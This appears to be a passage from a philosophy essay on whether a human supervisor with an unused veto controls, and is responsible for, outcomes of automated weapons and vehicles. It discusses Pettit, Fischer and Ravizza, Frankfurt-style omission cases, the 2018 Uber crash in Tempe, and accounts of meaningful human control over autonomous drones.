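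### Power held in reserve

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's term "standby control" fits the instructor better than "guidance". Someone has standby control, which Pettit has also called virtual control, if she lets a process run while it suits her and would correct it if it did not. Shand (2014), in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, illustrates the idea with a horse on a free rein. The horse may go where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins at any moment.

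Pettit's political theory depends on the claim that a power held in reserve is real even if its owner never uses it. In his view, a servant whose kindly master never interferes is still not free, because she makes her own choices only as long as the master's goodwill lasts. Standby control can also benefit people with little individual power. In notes for a lecture on democracy, Pettit (2024) allows that citizens may control the conduct of government "on an active or standby basis". If so, they can control officials whom they mostly leave alone.

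Theorists disagree about whether the servant is free. As Moen explains, some, such as Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer, hold that you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, even if someone has the power to interfere. Because the dispute is about freedom, Steiner could say that the horse is free to graze where it likes and still agree that the rider is able to stop it. Neither side has to claim that the rider influenced where the horse actually went.

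Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes Pettit's example of a ball rolling in a straight line past a series of side posts. The ball rolls straight because of how it was pushed, but the posts would keep it within bounds if something knocked it off course, which explains why it was bound to keep rolling straight. Pettit thinks social customs work in a similar way. People usually follow a custom because it is the done thing, but they would start acting out of self-interest if the custom came to disadvantage them too much.

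Standby control explains why a pattern is resilient, but not why it occurs. This describes an attentive supervisor well. Her readiness to intervene may not explain why the ship attacked those 50 objects, but it does explain why the ship would not have gone on to attack an airliner.

Hindriks doubts that the standby factor is always as inactive as Pettit supposes. In one of Pettit's examples, a golfer thinks of leaving her club when the fees go up, then remembers that membership is good for her professional contacts. Pettit says that self-interest takes over then. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably in control all along. He makes the same objection about slave owners. Pettit describes them as keeping slaves largely out of habit or moral conviction until a challenge made them consider the cost, but Hindriks points out that they had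 bought those slaves in a market for cheap labour.

An unused veto could have the same kind of hidden influence. Suppose the officers who set the ship's firing criteria know this supervisor will veto anything near a civilian air route, and they narrow the criteria to avoid arguing with her. Her veto has then shaped all 50 attacks even though she never used it, and the log would not show this.

### When readiness is part of what happens

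Pettit also compares standby control to a heating system, which comes on only when the temperature in a room strays too far from the target. Unlike the posts, which do nothing until the ball hits them, a thermostat measures the temperature all the time, and when the boiler is off, that is because the room is warm enough.

A supervisor has to monitor, as the thermostat does. Her presence beside the console would not keep a missile away from an airliner, because she has to notice the airliner first. So if she is ready to intervene, she is actually monitoring before there is anything to stop. She looks at the screen, compares what she sees with what a proper target looks like, and leaves the key alone because they match. The bare ability to press the key requires none of this activity. Even a supervisor asleep within reach of a working key has that ability, in the sense that she knows how to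 press it and nothing would prevent her if she woke.

Monitoring alone does not make a person part of the actual sequence that leads to an outcome. The instructor was watching Sally, and he stayed idle because of what he saw. But what he saw determined only whether he or Sally would steer the car round the corner, and had no effect on whether it turned right.

The coasting driver's car holds its course partly because he watches the road and finds nothing to correct. If he had seen a bend, he would have steered or braked, and the car would have gone somewhere else. This is a good reason to say that he is guiding the car and the instructor isn't, even though both keep their hands still.

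By this measure, the ship's supervisor is like the coasting driver. If she is monitoring, she doesn't use her veto because of what she sees on the screen. The ship's electrician left the launcher's power on throughout, but for reasons unrelated to the targets.

A critic can still object that all 50 attacks would have happened without her. But on a straight road the coasting driver makes no difference either, since an empty car would have rolled the same way. People who find it obvious that he is guiding the car have already accepted that someone can guide an outcome without changing it. Others, who find it obvious only that he *could* guide it, will say the same of the supervisor, and the example is unlikely to persuade them otherwise.

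### An airliner on the screen

Fischer and Ravizza's test helps establish whether a particular supervisor was monitoring. At the twenty-third alert, the object was a missile and she did nothing. To apply the test, we keep her actual state of mind the same but replace the missile with an airliner that the system has selected by mistake, climbing at an ordinary speed and transmitting a civilian identification signal. The question is whether she would have pressed the key within 12 seconds.

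The supervisor who checked every target and the one who watched for anything odd would both have seen the signal and intervened. To tell them apart we need a subtler change, such as an aircraft that fits the hostile profile but has begun to turn away. The supervisor who checks every target would probably notice the turn and see that it bears on whether the attack should go ahead, while the one watching for anything odd might not. Both respond to reasons, but the first responds to a wider range. Moderate responsiveness requires a regular pattern of recognition, which Fischer calls "minimally coherent", but a navy can't tell from that phrase how wide the pattern has to be.

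If the supervisor had stopped looking, the airliner's signal would have appeared on a screen she wasn't watching, and the attack would have gone ahead. Her key worked, so she had regulative control in at least a thin sense. But she fails the test, because nothing about the targets explained why she didn't use it.

But suppose the console has a separate alarm for civilian signals, which would have roused her in time. Whether she then passes depends on how we describe the mechanism. One could say the alarm would have changed it from daydreaming to paying attention, so her response to the alarm isn't evidence about the mechanism that actually operated. Or one could say the mechanism was always the supervisor together with her alarm, which responds to airliners quite well. Fischer gives no criterion for choosing between these descriptions. The second seems fair for civilian signals, the one danger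 the alarm covers, because a sensor was checking for them at every alert. It doesn't show that the mechanism would have responded to an aircraft turning away, which neither the sensor nor the supervisor was looking for.

If the key doesn't work, her own part of the test is unchanged. A careful supervisor would have recognised the airliner and pressed the key, but the missile would still have flown.

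Even with a working key, guidance control gives less protection than we might hope, because Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's mechanism to recognise reasons regularly but to act on them in only some scenarios. A supervisor who would recognise every airliner but freeze nine times out of ten still has a moderately responsive mechanism. That standard makes sense for deciding whether we may blame her for leaving the key alone, but no airline passenger would accept it as a standard of safety. Strong responsiveness is a much better measure of safety.

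Even a careful supervisor can lack ownership. If her superiors told her that the live console was a training simulator, she might examine all 50 targets properly without believing that her decisions had any effect in the world. She would be responding to reasons, but she would not have taken responsibility for the process in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. By contrast, a supervisor who decides at the start of her watch to trust the machine and read a novel has to answer for that decision, like the person who tossed the coin, but the process she has taken responsibility for isn't responsive to anything on the screen.

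### Whether alternatives come back in

There was no airliner at the twenty-third alert, but we decide whether the supervisor was in control by asking what she would have done if there had been one. This sounds much like asking whether she could have done otherwise, so Fischer and Ravizza may seem to be relying on an ability to do otherwise, which guidance control was not supposed to require.

Their reply, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report it, is that the imagined scenarios only show that the actual mechanism has "some actually operative dispositional feature". The agent does not have to be able to bring those scenarios about. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a room that is at 20 degrees. To find out whether it is working or stuck, we ask what it would read at 15. The answer describes the thermometer as it is now, in the warm room. Similarly, Sally could not have made the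 car go left, but as she turned right she was disposed to respond to a fallen tree.

The reply works only if someone can have this kind of disposition without being able to do otherwise. Michael Fara, who compared abilities to the fragility of a glass packed in foam, would probably say that Sally keeps her ability to go left and that the instructor only masks it. If so, she is more like an ordinary driver than Fischer and Ravizza suppose. They could concede this without much loss, because however we describe her ability, the car was not going to go left that day and she was still guiding it.

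A navy could test whether the supervisor is disposed to intervene without waiting for a disaster. It could show a false airliner on her console during a watch and see what she does. The result would be evidence about the twenty-third alert only if the same kind of mechanism was operating both times, and a supervisor who has heard that there may be tests this week is probably watching the screen more closely.

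## The drowning child and the dead abort button: responsibility for not intervening

A supervisor who never uses her veto does nothing to the weapon. If she is responsible for its attacks, it is because she failed to stop them, which is an omission. But the people in Frankfurt's and Fischer's examples all act, as when Jones votes Republican and Sally turns right. Even if they are responsible for their actions without having had an alternative, it doesn't follow that someone can be responsible for failing to do what she could not have done.

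Suppose that at the fifty-first alert the ship's system selects an airliner by mistake. The supervisor recognizes the civilian signal. But she was once reprimanded for vetoing an attack on a real threat, so she decides not to press the key, and the missile destroys the airliner. Investigators later discover that the cable behind her console had come loose that morning, so pressing the key would not have stopped the attack. She is plainly to blame for her decision. Is she also responsible for failing to save the airliner?

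### Sharks

In a similar case from Fischer and Ravizza, a man called John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He thinks he could rescue the child easily, but he can't be bothered, and he walks on. He doesn't know there are sharks between him and the child. If he had jumped in, they would have killed him before he got there.

Fischer holds John responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, who would have drowned anyway. Almost everyone who has written about the case agrees. It makes no difference that John believed he could save the child. In another of Fischer's examples, Sue wrongly thinks she can end a drought with a rain dance and refuses to dance because she hates the local farmers. Her refusal is spiteful, but it doesn't make her responsible for the drought.

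Praise seems to work the same way. A petty criminal decides not to rob an old man whose car has a flat tyre, unaware that five gunmen are guarding the car and would shoot him if he tried. He may deserve some credit for his decision, but Fischer doesn't think he is responsible for not robbing the man.

Fischer and Ravizza contrast John with Matthew, who sees a drowning child and dives in at once. If Matthew had considered walking on, overwhelming guilt would have forced him into the water. So he could not have failed to rescue the child, but he never felt that guilt, and he deserves full credit. In 1991 they concluded that a person can be responsible for doing something she could not have avoided, but is responsible for *not* doing something only if she could have done it. Fischer had already defended such an asymmetry between actions and omissions in *Responsibility and Failure*.

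On that view, the supervisor is not responsible for failing to save the airliner, because the loose cable would have kept the abort button from working. But an officer who fires a missile at an airliner is not excused by the fact that a second crew would have fired if he hadn't.

### Frankfurt's reply

In 1994 Frankfurt agreed that John is not responsible when there are sharks, but denied that this is because John was unable to save the child. He imagined a case without sharks, in which an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven any thought of a rescue from John's mind. John never began to think about a rescue, and walked on out of laziness. He could not have saved the child in this case either. But the desire that would have stopped him never arose, just as Matthew's guilt never did, so if Matthew deserves credit, John deserves blame.

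Two other philosophers reached similar conclusions that year. In Randolph Clarke's example, Sam promises to babysit and then forgets. A scientist monitoring Sam's thoughts would have stopped him from remembering, but never needs to. Clarke thinks Sam is responsible for not turning up. Sam is a closer match for an inattentive supervisor than John is, because he forgets to do his job rather than deciding not to do it.

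Alison McIntyre describes a forest ranger who has a duty to stop a fire by burning the timber in its path but does nothing because he is lazy. In one version, his fuel tank has leaked and his matches are wet. In another, his equipment works, but opponents of fire prevention have hired a neurologist who would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered acting. He could not have stopped the fire in either version. McIntyre holds him responsible for the fire's spread only when the equipment works, because then he would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried. Clarke similarly proposes that a person is responsible for not doing something only if she would have done it had she intended to and tried.

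Like the ranger with the wet matches, the supervisor with the loose cable has a duty to act and believes her equipment works. She would have failed if she had tried to intervene, so Clarke and McIntyre would clear her of failing to save the airliner, but not of failing to try.

### Fischer's revised account

Frankfurt's reply persuaded Fischer to give up the asymmetry. In the 1997 paper that became part of his book with Ravizza, Fischer argues that responsibility for omissions, like responsibility for actions, requires only guidance control. He distinguishes simple omissions from complex ones. The supervisor's not pressing the key is a simple omission, because it consists only in her not moving her hand. Her failure to stop the attack is complex, because it also depends on the cable and the missile.

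A simple omission has to pass the same test of responsiveness and ownership as an action. An omission has no obvious mechanism, so Fischer looks at whatever led the person to do what she did instead, such as John's decision to keep walking. For a complex omission, the outcome must also be sensitive to what the person's body does. It must be true that the attack would have stopped if she had pressed the key, assuming no triggering events other than those that actually occurred.

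This gives the verdicts most people want. With sharks in the water, John guides his own decision to walk on, but jumping in would not have saved the child, as it would have in Frankfurt's version. The supervisor with the loose cable likewise guides only her own hand.

McIntyre thinks people count as responsible too easily on this account. She imagines a guest at an entomologists' party who politely declines some fried crickets. He would have had to look at them more closely before deciding to eat them, and revulsion would then have made that decision impossible. She doubts that he is responsible for not eating them. Fischer accepts that he is, because revulsion played no part in his refusal. Similarly, a supervisor might fail to save an airliner because she was reading a novel, when she would have frozen if she had recognised it on her screen. Fischer would hold her responsible, and it would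 be odd for her to use panic as an excuse when she never felt any.

In a more troublesome variant, which Fischer and Ravizza credit to David Kaplan, the sharks are in a pen, and someone would have released them if John had jumped in. Under Fischer's definition, we leave out the release because it is a triggering event that never occurred. Without it, John would have saved the child if he had jumped in. By this definition, John therefore has guidance control of his failure to save the child when the sharks are penned, but not when they are loose. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* argues that there is no principled difference between the cases, and that if John isn't responsible when the sharks are loose, he isn't responsible when they are penned or in Frankfurt's version without sharks.

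The same difficulty could arise on the ship. Suppose the cable is sound, but a faulty circuit breaker would have tripped as soon as the supervisor pressed the key. If tripping counts as a triggering event, she is responsible for the loss of the airliner, but she would not be if the cable were loose. No board of inquiry would accept that distinction. Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, proposes that only a rational agent can be the counterfactual intervener. This would make the breaker just an obstacle, like the cable, but it would still distinguish a saboteur waiting to pull the plug from a device that does it automatically.

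In 2017 Fischer returned to a version of the asymmetry, in which responsibility for a complex omission requires the ability to do otherwise. This treats the breaker, the cable and the saboteur alike, but it also means that the lazy John, whom Frankfurt wanted to blame, is not responsible. *The puzzle(s) of Frankfurt-style omission cases*, a 2017 chapter, compares solving the problem to opening a can of worms. Still, on every position here, a supervisor whose button was already dead is responsible for her decision but not for the airliner.

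### Whether an unpressed key can cause an attack

We often speak as though omissions were causes. This may seem strange when the omission is leaving a key alone, because the key exerts no force on the fuel, launcher or software that make the missile fly. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* begins with a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. Most people would say his failure killed it. The usual reason is that the death depended on the failure, because the plant would have lived if he had watered it. If the supervisor's key works, the attack on the airliner depends on her inaction in the same way.

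But the outcome also depends on many other people's inaction, as in the case of the ship's electrician who left the launcher's power on. The plant would also have lived if the neighbours or the postman had watered it. If every such omission is a cause, we learn very little about the supervisor by calling her omission a cause.

The obvious difference is that watering the plant was the gardener's job. We could say that everyone's inaction was a cause, and use duty to decide whose inaction matters. This seems better than saying that an omission is a cause only if the person had a duty to act, because it would be strange if whether the gardener killed the plant depended on his contract. It also resembles criminal law, which generally punishes people for an omission only if they had a duty to act, as a parent has a duty to feed a child.

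Duty distinguishes the supervisor from the electrician when the target is an airliner, because stopping that attack was her job and not the electrician's. It is less helpful for the 50 attacks on proper targets. If her only duty was to stop wrong attacks, then she, like the electrician, had no duty to stop any of those 50. But if her orders required her to assess each target, she had a duty at every alert, which she either carried out or neglected. A navy must therefore require these assessments if it wants her silence to count as a judgement.

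In *The Causal and the Moral*, Carolina Sartorio (2003) argues that an omission can cause an outcome only if acting would have prevented it, whereas an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. If someone removes a bulletproof shield from in front of a man who is about to be shot, the removal is a cause of his death even if an accomplice would otherwise have removed the shield. But suppose a surgeon negligently fails to make a cut that might have removed a tumour, and the tumour turns out to have been too deep for anyone to remove. The surgeon is to blame for the omission, but it did not cause the patient's death. Sartorio explains that an action can create a threat or help it along, while an omission only lets an existing threat run its course, so the omission does not cause the outcome if the threat would have run its course anyway.

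So the supervisor with the dead key did not cause the airliner's destruction by leaving the key alone, though she might have caused it in another way. In another of Sartorio's examples, John can't save the child because he negligently released sharks into the water the day before. He is responsible for the death because he released the sharks, not because he failed to jump in. The same would be true of a supervisor who had carelessly unplugged the veto cable.

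Sartorio's work also raises a problem for the supervisor who judged every target. Sartorio distinguishes between deciding not to jump in and failing to decide to jump in. She argues that only the failure caused the child's death, because the child would also have drowned if John had dithered until it was too late. She compares this with giving a poisoned man a placebo when he needs the antidote. He dies because he didn't get the antidote, not because he got the placebo. By the same reasoning, the supervisor's 50 careful judgements seem irrelevant to why the missiles flew. Each missile flew because she didn't veto it, and it would also have flown if she had still been undecided when her 12 seconds ran out.

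One answer is that the careful supervisor's judgement explains why there was no veto, even if it did nothing more to launch the missile. Sartorio supports this in some of her later work, saying in the summaries of her *Papers* (2020) that causation by absences can explain how we are sensitive to reasons that were never present. The supervisor left the key alone partly because there was no civilian signal on her screen.

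### Four supervisors at one alert

Suppose the target is a real missile and the supervisor does not press the key. She may or may not be paying attention, and the key may work or may have been disconnected without her knowledge. If she is not paying attention, nothing will alert her before the time runs out.

| Supervisor | Guidance view: did the attack go ahead through her own response to the target? | Regulative view: could she have stopped it? |
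|---|---|---|
| Attentive, veto working | Yes. She left the key alone because the target looked hostile, and pressing it would have stopped the attack. | Yes. She was watching and the key worked. |
| Attentive, veto disconnected | No. Her judgement explains why she left the key alone, but the attack did not depend on the key. | No. Nothing she could have done would have stopped the missile. |
| Inattentive, veto working | No. Nothing about the target explains why she left the key alone. | Yes. The key was within reach and would have worked, though she would have had to look up. |
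| Inattentive, veto disconnected | No. She was not responding to the target, and the key had no effect. | No. Paying attention would not have helped. |

A guidance view denies control to the attentive supervisor with a dead key because nothing the supervisor did or left undone had any effect on the missile. The view does not require alternatives, so Sally had guidance control even though her instructor would have overruled her, because her own steering turned the car.

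The views differ only on the inattentive supervisor whose key works. On a stricter regulative view, she might lack control too, because she never noticed the alert, but that is harder to accept if she could have noticed it just by looking up.

Fischer's account of omissions also complicates the guidance view's answer. The supervisor read her novel instead of pressing the key. She would presumably have put it down if a shipmate had warned her that an airliner was approaching, so her mechanism responds to some reasons, and the key worked. Fischer could therefore say that she has guidance control of her *failure to stop the attack*. If the target had been an airliner, that would be enough to blame her. But it means only that the neglect was her own, not that she was guiding the attack, which would have gone ahead whatever target the system had selected.

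The inattentive supervisor with a dead key is just as careless, but her carelessness makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose the target was an airliner, and a technician should have checked the cable but didn't. The supervisor can say that her veto would have failed anyway, and the technician can say that she wouldn't have used a working one. Sartorio discusses a version of the beach case in which somebody else should have put the sharks in a cage. She thinks that person and John are jointly responsible for the child's death, because their failures together caused it, even though neither did alone.

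### The Uber test car in Tempe

A real crash resembles the case on which the two views disagree. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do immediately by braking or turning the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

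| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph under computer control | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve about 243 feet away; the software predicts a vehicle staying in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
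| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path.

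The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting. To stop the car in time, the operator would have had to brake hard about two seconds before the impact. The software had not yet recognised an emergency at that point, and the alarm came nearly two seconds later. Her veto window for stopping the car had therefore closed before she got any warning, so she could have used it only by watching the road herself.

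She was not watching the road. Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and an in-car camera showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her lawyers, however, said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

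Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

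People understandably blamed the operator, because she had a duty to watch, her controls worked, she had time to act, and Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been paying attention. These facts concern what she could and should have done, but they don't show that she was guiding the car. The software set the speed, kept the car in its lane, misread what was in front of it and held back the brakes. The operator didn't brake, for reasons that had nothing to do with Herzberg.

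About 23 minutes earlier, on her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The car continued safely, and no one would say she was guiding it during those seconds. Her relation to the car was the same on the second lap, when a person was crossing. Herzberg's death gave people a reason to blame the operator for not watching, but it can't mean that she was steering the car by not watching.

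A defender of Fischer's account could say that she had guidance control of her failure to brake. She chose to look at a phone, she would have put it down for a good enough reason, and the brakes worked. That supports holding her responsible for the failure, but it is still control of an omission. Her guilty plea doesn't imply any more control than that, because endangerment means exposing someone to danger.

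She may have affected the car in a different way, because her place in the driver's seat was part of the reason Uber let a car with limited emergency braking onto the road, whether or not she ever looked up. Uber had its software hold back emergency braking for a second, partly to give the operator time to take over. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking during computer-controlled driving because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and it relied on the remaining operator to make up for what the car could not do.

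## The drone and the surrendering soldiers: three accounts of control over weapons

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) describes a case in which nobody is watching, whereas in Tempe someone sat within reach of the brake. A commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone comes across a column of enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender, misidentifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them.

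If a human controller had chosen to bomb the column, he would probably be responsible for it. When the drone bombs it instead, some critics see a responsibility gap. Himmelreich says there is a gap when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility performs an action, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been. The usual argument for a gap works by elimination. The drone is not responsible because it is not a moral agent, and the commander is not responsible because he had no control over whether it bombed those men.

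So the argument depends on what it takes to control a weapon. Three philosophical accounts differ on this, and they differ even more when someone on the ground can veto the drone's attacks.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions for meaningful human control. Responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Ownership becomes *tracing*, which requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly blame her for them.

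The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. A machine can give the right answers without passing that kind of test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program relied only on the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The drone may have a similar fault if it identifies enemy soldiers by their uniforms, weapons and vehicles. Those features usually mark a legitimate target, but a soldier who surrenders is still wearing his uniform, so the drone could still classify him as a target.

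The drone can make one mistake and still meet the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a reasonable level of reliability. It may pass if it recognises 99 surrenders in 100, but if it has no means of recognising a surrender, it fails wherever soldiers might surrender to it.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved means well. The programmers may know that the drone can't recognise a surrender but assume that commanders will allow for this, while the commander accepts responsibility for the drone but overestimates what it can do. In that case, nobody both understands the drone's limits and accepts responsibility for it.

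The verdict changes if the commander knows that the drone ignores surrenders and sends it because that gives him an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to his reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The same drone could therefore bomb the same men and be under control in one case but not in the other. A commander can have meaningful control of a weapon and still use it wrongly, as a murderer can with a gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such control is necessary for a weapon to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

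Neither condition includes a veto. The system may track the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition may have finished her work months before the attack. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they think a person can be in control from a distance in space and time. They therefore consider a veto unnecessary, though they don't expect it to be easy to do without one. Before sending the drone out, the commander would have to weigh its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, the risk of enemy tampering, and much else. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this.

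A veto is not enough either. Suppose the drone sends its camera picture to a supervisor, who has 20 seconds to stop each attack. If the picture shows only warm shapes on a dark road, she can't see that the men have their hands up. She can stop the attack, but neither she nor the drone responds to the surrender.

If the supervisor had a clearer picture, the arrangement could pass because of her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators and their displays as part of the system. If she would notice a white flag and stop the attack, the system responds to surrenders, even in a month when nobody surrenders and she never touches the button. A strength of this account is that it explains why her readiness matters without requiring her to use the veto.

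However, the weapon can be under human control even if she does not control it. Suppose engineers improve the software until it recognises a surrender as well as she does. The system then tracks the relevant reasons even while she is asleep, and the officer who deployed the drone can satisfy the tracing condition, so the weapon is under meaningful human control although she plays no part in it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do give people in her position a duty, part of which they must carry out before their shift begins. In their example, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when the system later leaves him no way to do it. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so the fault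 may lie with them. By the same reasoning, the drone's supervisor should find out, before she agrees to watch her screen, whether it would show a white flag.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) develop the tracking condition further. They distinguish, as Baum and colleagues explain, proximal reasons, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from distal ones, such as the plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way correctly throughout the trip and still fail to follow that plan. Similarly, suppose the drone's commander hopes to persuade a demoralised enemy to surrender. Fifty attacks on legitimate targets might wreck that plan even if none of them was a mistake, and a supervisor who judges attacks one at a time would find this hard to notice.

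Sometimes the relevant reasons don't settle whether to attack. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) presents such cases as a problem for both conditions. Suppose half the column have dropped their rifles and the other half are still holding theirs. If the reasons for attacking and for waiting are too different to compare, the supervisor can't use the tracking condition to decide whether to veto the attack.

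### An order that settles the outcome

Himmelreich models his own account on regulative control. He calls it robust tracking control, and he too borrows from Nozick, but what has to be tracked is an order instead of a moral reason. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is some order she can give.
2. In every relevantly similar situation, the outcome would occur if she gave it.
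3. In every relevantly similar situation, the outcome would not occur if she didn't give it.

The first clause takes "order" loosely, so it covers a mission typed into a drone's computer. The second makes the control robust by ruling out cases where the outcome only happened to follow the order this once. The third requires the outcome to depend on her. A person who orders the sun to rise each morning satisfies the second clause but not the third, because the sun would have risen anyway. Himmelreich leaves open how to decide which situations are relevantly similar, as philosophers who use such definitions usually do.

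He first applies the definition to a simple case in which a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The commander controls whether the bombing happens. In a second case, the commander orders a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it finds and bombs one. In similar situations it might have bombed another target, or none, so this particular bombing did not track the order.

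The commander did, however, control the *risk* of harm, though not the harm itself. If he gave the order, a drone would be out looking for targets and might bomb some. If he didn't, it would bomb nothing. Himmelreich calls the bombing of this target a particular outcome, and calls the broader result, in which the drone is out and bombs either some target or none, a probabilistic outcome. The definition has to include the drone being out, because "it bombs something or it doesn't" is also true of a drone in a hangar.

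The surrendering soldiers fit the same pattern. The commander did not control whether the drone bombed those men, but he controlled whether they were exposed to the risk. Many people will feel that he is responsible for the bombing all the same, and Himmelreich shows that this feeling is one part of a trilemma. These three claims cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control the bombing of these men.
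- People are responsible only for what they control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these men.

Followers of Fischer and Ravizza can reject the first claim, because in Himmelreich's view the commander did have guidance control of the bombing. Some philosophers reject the second because they think luck can affect what a person is responsible for, so that of two equally careless drivers, only the one who hits a child is responsible for a death. Others reject it because they think it is enough that the outcome reflects the person's judgements and attitudes, or that it results from an earlier choice the person controlled. Himmelreich rejects the third claim and thinks the commander is responsible for taking a risk with these men's lives.

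Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, but not which. He is obviously responsible, and Himmelreich thinks the killer's control over the broader outcome is enough to explain why. Unlike the killer, a commander may have good intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but people can still ask him why he took the risk.

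The commander cannot easily plead ignorance either, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and an army would normally have tested how often this one does. But the account misses that the dead soldiers' complaint is against this commander in particular. A commander whose drone bombed the column and one whose identical drone met nobody controlled exactly the same risk. Himmelreich can accept that, since he doesn't claim that outcomes affect how responsible a person is. The soldiers' families, though, would probably say that only the commander whose drone bombed the column owes them an explanation.

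His use of the definition also has a gap, because he offers it only as a sufficient condition for control, and a commander who fails to meet it might have control of some other kind. This does little to weaken his main argument, which requires only that the commander controlled at least one thing.

### Asleep at the console

Suppose the drone again has a supervisor, with a clear picture, 20 seconds and a button that always works, and it has just selected the column. The outcome we are considering is that the men are spared. The supervisor can order the drone to abort. If she did, it would spare the men, and if she didn't, it would bomb them. She meets all three clauses of Himmelreich's definition, so she controls whether these particular men live, which the commander never did. The definition therefore captures exactly what a veto adds.

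Suppose the operator is asleep. The drone would still spare the men if she gave the order, and it will bomb them if she doesn't. Only the first condition is open to doubt, since she can't give the order until she wakes up. If that rules her out, suppose instead that she is awake and reading a novel. She can then press the button whenever she likes, so she meets the definition even though she hasn't looked at the screen.

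She meets the definition because it covers only what would follow from her order, not what would lead her to give it. She meets it whether the men on the screen are surrendering or attacking, and whether or not she would notice the difference.

A second supervisor produces the opposite problem. If a colleague also has a working veto and might use it, the third clause fails, because the colleague might spare the men even if the first supervisor did nothing. This implies that an attentive supervisor loses control when someone else joins the watch, which seems odd. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that each person in the military hierarchy has a separate domain, but real armies may well prefer to have two people at the console.

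One scheme for scoring human control also fails to account for the operator's attention. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates a state's control over a cyber weapon on five dimensions: its ability to understand the weapon, predict its behaviour, override it, intervene in time and audit its decisions afterwards. Override carries the greatest weight, 0.30. A weapon gets full marks on that dimension if a designated operator can abort at any time, even if that operator is not monitoring it.

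One could reply that the sleeping supervisor has control but isn't exercising it. Similarly, we say a woman controls her savings account while she sleeps, because nobody else may spend the money and she can spend it when she wakes. The reply also explains why we blame the supervisor, who had the power to save the men and didn't use it.

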